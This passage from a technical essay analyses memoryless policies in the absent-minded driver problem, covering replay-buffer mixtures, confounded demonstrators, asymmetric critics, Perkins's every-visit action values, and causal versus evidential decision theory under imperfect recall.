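Suppose the buffer contains 1,000 trips by a driver who always exits and 1,000 by a driver who always continues. All 2,000 trips visit s1 and 1,000 visit s2, so the weights on X are 2/3 and 1/3, the same as for a single driver with b = 1/2. But every EXIT in the buffer happened at s1, so Q-learning gives EXIT a value of 0, compared with 4/3 for the single driver. The CONTINUE samples come equally from both junctions, and the value of CONTINUE settles at 1.

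The two actions have different occupancy weights because action and junction are now correlated across the whole buffer, even though each driver's choice was independent of the junction. Only the driver who never exits reaches s2, so every EXIT at X was taken at s1.

In this case the greedy policy happens to improve. It always continues and earns 1, while Q-learning on the data from b = 1/2 produced a policy that earns 0. But the buffer contains no example of exiting at s2, so no reweighting of it could reveal the payoff of 4.

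Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that any mixture of policies produces the same expected visits to every state and action as some single policy that depends only on the state. The theorem needs a mild condition on the visit counts, which always holds with γ below 1. They use it to extend results about ordinary policies to replay buffers and to data from several people, such as the doctors who treat a patient. For the driver's buffer, the equivalent policy exits half the time at s1 and never at s2. This policy depends on the hidden state, so no memoryless driver could follow it. A theorem that assumes data from an observation-based policy therefore doesn't automatically extend to a buffer filled by several such policies.

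The size of the effect depends on how different the policies are. Mixing equal numbers of trips at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 again gives visits in the ratio 2 to 1, and the entry for EXIT is 1.30, close to 4/3. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 the ratio is the same, but the entry is only 0.61. A buffer that contains only data from recent versions of a slowly changing policy should therefore do little harm.

Importance weighting can correct for a mixture if the buffer records the probability of each action under the policy that took it, but the variance may be large. At p = 2/3, a trip past both junctions by the driver with p = 0.1 gets a weight of (0.667/0.1)², or about 44. Dividing the trip's probability at p = 2/3 by its average probability under the two policies instead reduces the weight to 1.08, and the estimate is still correct on average. The average has to be over whole trips, because averaging the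 action probabilities at X first would again hide the link between the action and the junction.

### Demonstrators who see the hidden state

Human demonstrations often come from someone who knows more than the learner will. Suppose the demonstrator can tell the junctions apart and intends to continue at s1 and exit at s2, but does the opposite 10% of the time at each. The demonstrator earns 3.33 per trip on average.

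In 1,000 trips there are about 100 exits at s1, worth 0 each, and 810 at s2, worth 4 each. The entry for EXIT is therefore 3,240/910, or about 3.56, well above 2, the limit for data from any memoryless driver. CONTINUE leads back to X in 900 cases and ends with a payoff of 1 in another 90, so Q-learning gives it a value of 3.33. A learner that picks the action with the higher value therefore always exits and earns 0.

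More trips wouldn't change this, and a better demonstrator would make it worse. One who never errs would exit only at s2, so EXIT would have a value of 4. The data contain the results of exiting at the right moment, which the learner can't choose to do.

Here a hidden variable affects both the action and its result, which statisticians call confounding. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a physician whose decision to prescribe a drug depends on the patient's mood and wealth, which also affect the patient's health but which the hospital does not record. They point out that partial observability alone need not cause confounding. For example, the driver with b = 1/2 tosses a coin at X, and the result does not depend on the junction. That driver's log still has the wrong occupancy weights for other policies, but the comparison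 between the two actions at each visit is fair.

The transitions in the data are also misleading. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes this problem for actions that depend on an unobserved part of the state. After the demonstrator continues at X, X comes up again 91% of the time, compared with 66% for a memoryless driver who continues equally often.

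In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) study how to predict the return of a policy that sees only observations, using data from a policy that acts on the hidden state. They conclude that the traditional methods don't apply. With importance weighting, for example, the error can be large. Someone who has only the demonstrator's actions might estimate the behavior policy from how often each action occurs at X, which gives 52% for CONTINUE. Importance ratios that use this figure predict a return of 3.03 for a driver with p = 2/3, whose expected return is actually 1.33.

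The product of ratios would give the correct return for every p if the log recorded the demonstrator's actual probability of each action, which is 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the junction. The log would not need to include the junction itself. Robots and computer programs can often record these probabilities, but people usually can't report them.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) recovers a policy's value using proxy variables, which are other recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden state. On the driver's road, the order of the visits within a trip would be a perfect proxy, because the first visit is always to s1. The evaluator can use this order even though the driver can't. In a hospital, it is much harder to know whether the records contain good enough proxies, because checking would require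 the variables that weren't recorded.

Zhang and Bareinboim propose a learner that asks the demonstrator, in their example a physician, for the intended action and treats the answer as part of the observation. It can then learn when to follow that intention and when to do something else. A driver who simply followed the advice of a demonstrator in the passenger seat would earn 3.33 per trip. Intentions can help even when the demonstrator performs poorly. In the paper's simulated hospital, the physician did worse than random treatment, yet a learner that took the physician's intentions into account did better than standard algorithms. Because the learner has to ask the demonstrator, the method can't be used when only the log is available.

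Copying the demonstrator without estimating values avoids the worst outcome here. A memoryless driver who matches the demonstrator's frequencies at X continues 52% of the time and earns 1.27, still below 4/3. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that directly imitating an expert who sees more than the learner is suboptimal. The expert's choices don't account for what the learner will be unable to see.

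### Critics that see the hidden state

In a simulator, the learner can use the hidden state during training, as long as the final policy doesn't need it. Asymmetric actor-critic methods give the state to the critic, which estimates values, and only observations to the actor. The critic then has separate values for s1 and s2, so one-step backups use the value of the junction just reached instead of an average over both. A driver who learns from its own trips settles at p = 1/3 when the critic receives only X, but the same updates lead to 2/3 when the critic receives the junction. In the control problem that Gözel solves, a critic with the full state likewise makes the actor's average update zero at the best memoryless policy.

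Such a critic does not average over hidden states, so the actor does. The actor makes one update per visit, using the value of the state actually visited, so each state's weight is proportional to its visits in the training data. These weights are correct if the data come from the actor's current policy, but if the data come from the log at b = 1/2, the driver still ends up at p = 5/6, even with a perfect critic. With access to the state, the training program can correct the weights by computing a separate ratio for each state, 1 at s1 and p/b at s2.

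This probably applies to the first method of this kind, by Pinto and colleagues. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) explain that it used a memoryless version of DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, and that its camera images showed almost the entire workspace. Because so little was hidden, the weights would hardly have mattered.

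Baisero and Amato focus more on policies that have memory. The state then isn't enough for the critic, because it doesn't include what the actor remembers. In one of their tasks, the agent must visit a priest to learn which way heaven is. At the fork between heaven and hell, a critic given only the state assigns the same value to an agent that has visited the priest and one that hasn't. Their method solves this by giving the critic both the state and the history, and it was the only method tested that learned the two versions of this task.

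They also warn that a state-only critic is generally biased for memoryless policies, because it averages over all the observations the state could have produced. This warning seems too strong for the actor's updates. Once the state and action are fixed, a memoryless actor's future doesn't depend on the observation it received before acting. The biased value is only a baseline, subtracted equally for both actions, so its error cancels on average. The driver's critic has no bias, because both junctions always produce X.

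The same reasoning explains what inputs a critic needs in general. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the state and the actor's memory are enough, because together they determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The memory alone is not enough, since the same memory can occur in different states. In simulations where one drone chases another using a camera, this critic learned faster than one with its own encoding of the history and matched its final performance. Its advantage over a critic given only the state was small, and appeared when a wall could hide the target.

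Ebi and colleagues prove that the extra information can be any signal that depends on the state, not just the full state. As long as the critic also has the complete history, the actor's updates remain correct on average. The signal can even be the action that an expert would take, so the demonstrator who misled Q-learning could advise the critic without biasing the updates, though the driver would still need to collect its own trips.

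All of these guarantees average over visits made by the current policy. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) make this explicit in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, where the learner samples states according to the current policy's discounted visit counts. These are the right weights for the discounted return from the start. Their error bound for a critic without the state includes a term for the difference between what the full history and the learner's memory imply about the hidden state. Giving the critic the state removes this term, but it can make the actor's task harder, because the actor must fit one set of action preferences to advantages that now differ between states its memory doesn't distinguish.

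## Changing the action at one visit or at every visit

The critics and weightings above all concern the same kind of action value, the return if the driver takes an action at one visit to X and then goes back to its policy. But once a learner with a table prefers a new action at X, it takes that action at both junctions. One can therefore define a second kind of value, the return if the driver takes the action whenever it sees X. The two kinds can rank actions differently if X comes up more than once in an episode.

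On the version of the road where exiting at s1 gives a reward of 2, a driver who always exits gets 2. Continuing at one visit would give 4, but continuing at every visit would give only 1. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out, no policy the driver could have chosen at the start produces a one-time deviation like this.

Neither value is a mistake. With these payoffs the true return is

J(p) = 2(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + p² = 2 + 2p − 3p²

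At p = 0, the slope of the return is 2, which is the one-visit value of CONTINUE minus that of EXIT. The one-visit values therefore correctly predict that continuing a little more often raises the return, which peaks at 7/3 when p = 1/3. The every-visit values correctly predict that switching completely to CONTINUE lowers the return by 1.

### Perkins's action values

Perkins built a learning method on every-visit values in 2001. The value of action a at observation x differs from the usual one in three ways:

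- It counts rewards from the first visit to x in the episode.
- It assumes that the learner takes a at every visit to x.
- It discounts rewards from the start of the episode, not from the visit.

For example, if x always first occurs at step 2 and rewards r₂ and r₃ follow, the value is γ²r₂ + γ³r₃, whereas the usual value is r₂ + γr₃.

The main theorem concerns deterministic policies. Such a policy has the highest-valued action at every observation exactly when it is locally optimal, meaning that no change of action at a single observation would raise the true return. The proof rests on the equation behind Pendrith and McGarity's stability result, now written with action values. If π′ takes a at x and otherwise agrees with π, and Pₓ is again the probability of reaching x, then

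J(π′) − J(π) = Pₓ [Q(x, a) − Q(x, π(x))]

so a has a higher value than the current action exactly when switching to it raises the return. Every-visit values satisfy this equation however often x comes up, and discounting from the start makes it hold for any γ. The theorem covers any learner that sorts its histories into finitely many groups and picks one action for each group, so it also applies to policies with a few bits of memory.

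X is the driver's only observation, so the every-visit values are the returns of the two deterministic policies. With the original payoffs, EXIT is worth 0 and CONTINUE is worth 1. The method therefore finds "always continue", the best deterministic memoryless policy, but does not find the random policy worth 4/3. One could add table entries for a few biased coins, such as "continue with probability 0.7 at every visit", which would have a value of 1.33, but each added entry needs its own trial episodes.

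### What the learner has to do differently

In Perkins's method, the learner estimates an every-visit value by picking an observation and an action, taking that action at every visit to the observation for a whole episode, and following its policy everywhere else. It then uses the return after the first visit to update the value of that one observation-action pair. An ordinary Monte Carlo learner can learn about several explored actions from one episode, so Perkins's method makes less use of its data.

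It avoids a problem that full returns alone don't solve. In one of Perkins's examples, the learner sees the same observation twice and chooses action 0 or 1 each time. Suppose it earns 0 for taking action 0 twice, 1 for taking action 1 twice, 2 for 0 then 1, and 3 for 1 then 0. If the learner nearly always takes action 0, almost every episode containing action 1 also contains action 0. With full returns, the entry for action 1 is then about 2.5, while the entry for action 0 is near 0, so the learner switches to action 1. After the switch, the entry for action 0 becomes about 2.5 and the entry for action 1 about 1, so the learner switches back.

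Perkins proves that Sarsa with occasional random actions fails to converge in this problem for every trace parameter λ from 0 to 1, if the rate of random actions is low enough. Sarsa instead alternates between the best and the worst deterministic policy. This refuted a conjecture, which Perkins attributes to Pendrith among others, that a λ close enough to 1 would ensure convergence. The every-visit values are 0 and 1, so Perkins's learner keeps taking action 1, although choosing between the actions with a fair coin would earn 1.5. The proof relies on abrupt switches between actions, and Perkins leaves open whether a learner whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its entries could also fail to converge.

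Perkins tested the method on a version of the 11-cell grid world, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of policy. The reward is 1 for reaching one final cell, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.04 for any other step.

| What the policy uses | Number of policies | When the last run settled | Returns of the final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 256 | Episode 4,551 | 0.243 in all runs |
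| Current and previous observation | 4,194,304 | Episode 3,608,635 | 0.622 in 75 runs, 0.304 in 25 |
| Current observation and one bit of memory | 16,777,216 | Some not settled after 10 million episodes | 0.119 to 0.622, among runs at a local optimum |

The runs that hadn't settled were mostly switching between two or three neighboring policies of nearly equal value, one of them locally optimal. Average returns came close to their final level much sooner, after about 1,000 episodes for memoryless policies and 10,000 for the others. A quarter of the runs with one step of history ended at locally optimal policies, which no single change could improve but which were worth half as much as those the other runs found.

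In 2002, Perkins compared the method with Sarsa at λ = 0.9 in the same grid world. Sarsa found the best memoryless policy in every run, within about 200,000 steps. The best version of Perkins's method learned about as fast, but five of 1,000 runs ended at policies that never reach a final cell. Another version guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every change of policy is an improvement. Even with that probability set at 1%, the formula required nearly two million samples of each action value before the first full comparison, and 68 of 1,000 runs still ended at policies that never reach a final cell.

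So the theorem didn't lead to better results here. It may have saved some tuning, since Perkins spent about two days trying to get Sarsa to work before copying the exact design of an earlier study.

### Causal and evidential drivers

Two philosophical theories of rational choice differ in much the same way. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, while evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect after learning that one has taken it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* applies both theories to repeated observations. A causal driver at X assumes that changing the choice there leaves the choice at the other junction unchanged. An evidential driver treats the choice at X as evidence of the same choice at the other junction, because the junctions look identical and the driver reasons the same way at each.

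The driver also needs probabilities for being at s1 and s2, which two well-known rules provide. The self-indication assumption weights each position by the expected number of times the decision maker is there. For a driver with p = 1/2, this gives 2/3 for s1 and 1/3 for s2, which are the occupancy weights. The self-sampling assumption, in the form relevant here, keeps the probability of each whole trip and divides it equally among that trip's visits to X. This gives 3/4 and 1/4, which is the within-trip average and would be wrong for a table entry. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both rules for the driver under other names and did not firmly favor either.

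People also call the two positions "thirding" and "halving", after the Sleeping Beauty problem. A sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. On waking, a halver gives heads a probability of 1/2, while a thirder gives it 1/3 because only one in three wakings follows heads.

A causal driver who uses the self-indication assumption values an action at X by averaging its state-level values with the occupancy weights. A Monte Carlo learner following the same policy stores the same value. The two actions have equal values at p = 2/3, so a driver who planned to continue with probability 2/3 has no reason to change that plan on reaching X.

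Piccione and Rubinstein prove that any policy with the highest true return passes this test. This follows from the episodic counterpart of Jaakkola and colleagues' improvement theorem, because no small change to such a policy can raise its return. Aumann and colleagues conclude that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict.

Evidential decision theory is paired with the self-sampling assumption. The trip on which the driver continues and then exits has probability p(1 − p), and the assumption assigns half of that to each junction. The payoff is 4 in both cases, so the halves add up to 4p(1 − p). Every other trip likewise contributes its probability times its payoff, so the value of continuing with probability p at X is exactly J(p). An evidential driver can therefore work out p = 2/3 at the junction, without having planned in the bar. A 2010 paper by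 Briggs set out both pairings of a decision theory with a rule for beliefs.

If there are several observations, the evidential value of an action at x is the expected payoff of an episode that reaches x when the agent takes that action at every visit to x. Perkins's action value is the same, except that it leaves out rewards received before the first visit to x, which the action can't change.

### Why the beliefs must match the theory

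The other two pairings miscount visits. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example for causal theory with self-sampling, a fair coin decides whether someone passes a spot once or twice. At each visit, a stranger offers a bet that pays $1.10 in the one-visit case and costs $1 otherwise. A causal reasoner with self-sampling gives each case a probability of 1/2, so the bet seems to be worth 5 cents. But always accepting loses 45 cents on average, because someone in the two-visit case accepts twice and loses $2. A causal reasoner with self-indication gives the one-visit case a probability of 1/3 and refuses. An evidential reasoner with self-sampling also refuses, because accepting now means accepting both times in the two-visit case.

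*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows the opposite error in a variant of Sleeping Beauty. Choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking after tails. Left is the better policy because it earns 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for Right. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, and so picks Right. This calculation counts the extra waking twice, since it raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and also doubles the payoff from Right.

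Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox with random policies has a similar cause. Their driver uses the occupancy weights and assumes that a new p will apply at this junction and any later one. This counts s2 both as a junction where the driver may already be and as one the driver may reach from s1. The only p the driver would not want to change under this reasoning is 4/9, which earns 32/27, or about 1.19. Repeatedly maximizing the excursions objective of Graves and colleagues, each time on data from the latest policy, leads to the same p.

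Aumann, Hart and Perry work through a related example in *The Forgetful Passenger*. A passenger who can't tell two places apart may buy a $30 lottery ticket at each. At the first place, the ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning $100, so buying it loses $5 on average. Half of all trips go on to the second place, where the chance is 1/2 and buying gains $20 on average. Buying whenever possible therefore gains an average of −5 + ½ × 20 = $5 per trip, although buying only at the first place would lose $5. Weighting the places by occupancy gives an average gain of $10/3 per visit, which over an average of 1.5 visits per trip is also $5.

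### A consistent policy can be a bad one

A policy can pass the causal test without being optimal. Suppose EXIT gives a return of 1 at s1 and 0 at s2, and CONTINUE at both gives 2. The optimal policy is to always continue. Always exiting returns only 1, but it passes the test. A driver following this policy is certainly at s1, and continuing just this once would lead to s2, where the driver would exit and get 0 instead of 1.

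The true return is now 1 − p + 2p², with a slope of 4p − 1. Three policies pass the causal test: p = 0, p = 1 and p = 1/4, where the two one-visit entries are equal. The policy p = 1/4 earns 0.875, less than any other memoryless policy. A learner that takes small steps toward the action with the higher one-visit entry ends at p = 0 if it starts below 1/4, and at p = 1 if it starts above. Perkins's method always finds the best policy, because its values are 1 for EXIT and 2 for CONTINUE under any current policy.

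| Payoffs: EXIT at s1, EXIT at s2, CONTINUE at both | Every-visit values of EXIT and CONTINUE | Return after small steps on one-visit values | Best memoryless return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1 | 0 and 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 2 and 1 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the start | 2 |

Many people see this case as a serious objection to the causal reading. The driver reasons as if the person at s2 were someone else with fixed habits, but a driver persuaded to continue at s1 would be persuaded by the same argument at s2. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) make a similar point against Aumann and colleagues in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, where they ask why the driver should believe that a change of action is "only a one shot event" when identical circumstances will come up later.

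Aumann and colleagues reply that a driver at one junction can determine the action only there. Because the driver is absent-minded, he has to coordinate his actions across the junctions while still in the bar. On this view, the causal test checks a plan but isn't meant to choose one. A driver who planned always to continue would find at X that CONTINUE is worth 2 and EXIT 1/2, and would keep to the plan.

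This answer is good for someone who can compare whole plans before setting out, but it doesn't help a learner that starts with a poor policy and has only one-visit values to improve it with. The causal assumption is also false for such a learner, because changing the table changes the action at both junctions. The assumption is a good guide only to small changes, for which the improvement theorem holds.

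Gilboa went further than Aumann and colleagues by modeling the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this changes the problem. In Gilboa's game, one agent could always exit while the other always continues, which earns 0 or 4 with equal probability, or 2 on average. A single driver who sees only X cannot do this. Piccione and Rubinstein find both the one-visit and the every-visit assumption appealing in some situations, but neither valid in every situation.

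Evidential reasoning solves the 1-0-2 case because both choices happen at the same observation. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that with only one observation, the policies that pass the evidential test are exactly the optimal ones. With several observations, suboptimal policies can pass too. In Pendrith and McGarity's four-policy table, an evidential reasoner who treats the choice at one observation as no evidence about the choice at the other would stay at the policy that earns 1 when another earns 2. Every optimal policy passes the evidential test, and every policy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one, but neither converse is true.

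The evidential test must also include random choices. In one example, a learner sees the same observation up to twice, chooses among L, C and R, and earns 5 only for L followed by R. Always taking the same action earns 0, so Perkins's deterministic values are all 0. If the current policy always takes C, changing the action at one visit also earns 0. But choosing L and R with equal probability at each visit earns 5/4 on average. Always taking C therefore passes the causal test, although it is not a local maximum.

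### Predictions as extra visits

In the driver's problem, the same person makes both choices. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether the causal test can also work when someone else's behavior depends on the agent's policy. They start with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal theory ordinarily recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside.

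But if the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, the simulated and real choices are like two junctions that give the same observation. If the agent assigns probability ½ to being in each situation, taking only the opaque box has a causal advantage of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues cite several earlier writers for this idea, including Neal, Aaronson and Taylor.

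The visit counts matter when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose it tosses a coin, simulates the agent after tails, and randomly decides whether to fill the box after heads, which makes it 75% accurate. The agent then makes 1.5 choices per run on average, a third of them simulated. The causal advantage per choice is ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying by the 1.5 choices per run gives $499,000, which is the difference between the two policies' expected payoffs of $750,000 and $251,000.

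Cooper and colleagues then let the other party's policy be a more general function of the agent's policy. Some polynomials correspond exactly to a finite number of simulations, and a sequence of simulation models can approximate any other continuous function. For differentiable functions, they also construct beliefs that work without any simulations. In each setting, they prove a version of the driver's result: the best policies pass the causal test, or are limits of policies that pass it in the approximate models.

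The causal test is again too weak to identify the best policy. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, Theodora, who has to choose twice without remembering the first time. Theodora acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times at each choice and then usually followed the majority. Three policies pass the test for Dorothea: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy, with an expected payoff of 2.19, while 0.36 is the worst possible, with a payoff of 1.68.

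In some cases where the other party's behavior jumps as the agent's policy changes, no reasonable rule for beliefs makes the best policy pass. The approach also requires actions at different times to be drawn independently once the policies are fixed.

Even in problems without predictors, the original theorem can fail if observations do not divide the decision points into separate groups, as Board shows with a counterexample in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*. Observations do not divide them this way if, for instance, a driver recognizes s1 on reaching it but at s2 considers both junctions possible.

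### Computing policies that pass the test

Although the causal test is weak, algorithms are now commonly designed to find policies that pass it. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the test to games with several forgetful players and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, though it may have none of the usual kinds. For a single decision maker, finding the best policy is NP-hard, while simple gradient steps can find a policy that approximately passes the test.

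*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 61 problems. Some model an agent that can't tell a simulated test from the real world, some model privacy rules that require an agent to forget, and the rest are random. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Among methods that look only for a policy that passes the causal test, regret matching was consistently faster than gradient steps, often by orders of magnitude. Its policies were at least as good, and often better.

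Regret matching keeps a running total for each action at each observation. After every round, it subtracts the policy's average value from the action's one-visit value, multiplies the difference by the expected number of visits, and adds the result to the total. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. For the driver with the original payoffs, starting at p = 1/2, the next four values of p are 1, 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66. The first steps are as large as those that made the greedy driver alternate forever, but the totals still include the results from earlier policies, so the swings quickly shrink. When the payoffs are 1, 0 and 2 and p starts at 0.2, regret matching moves to "always exit" after one round and stays there.
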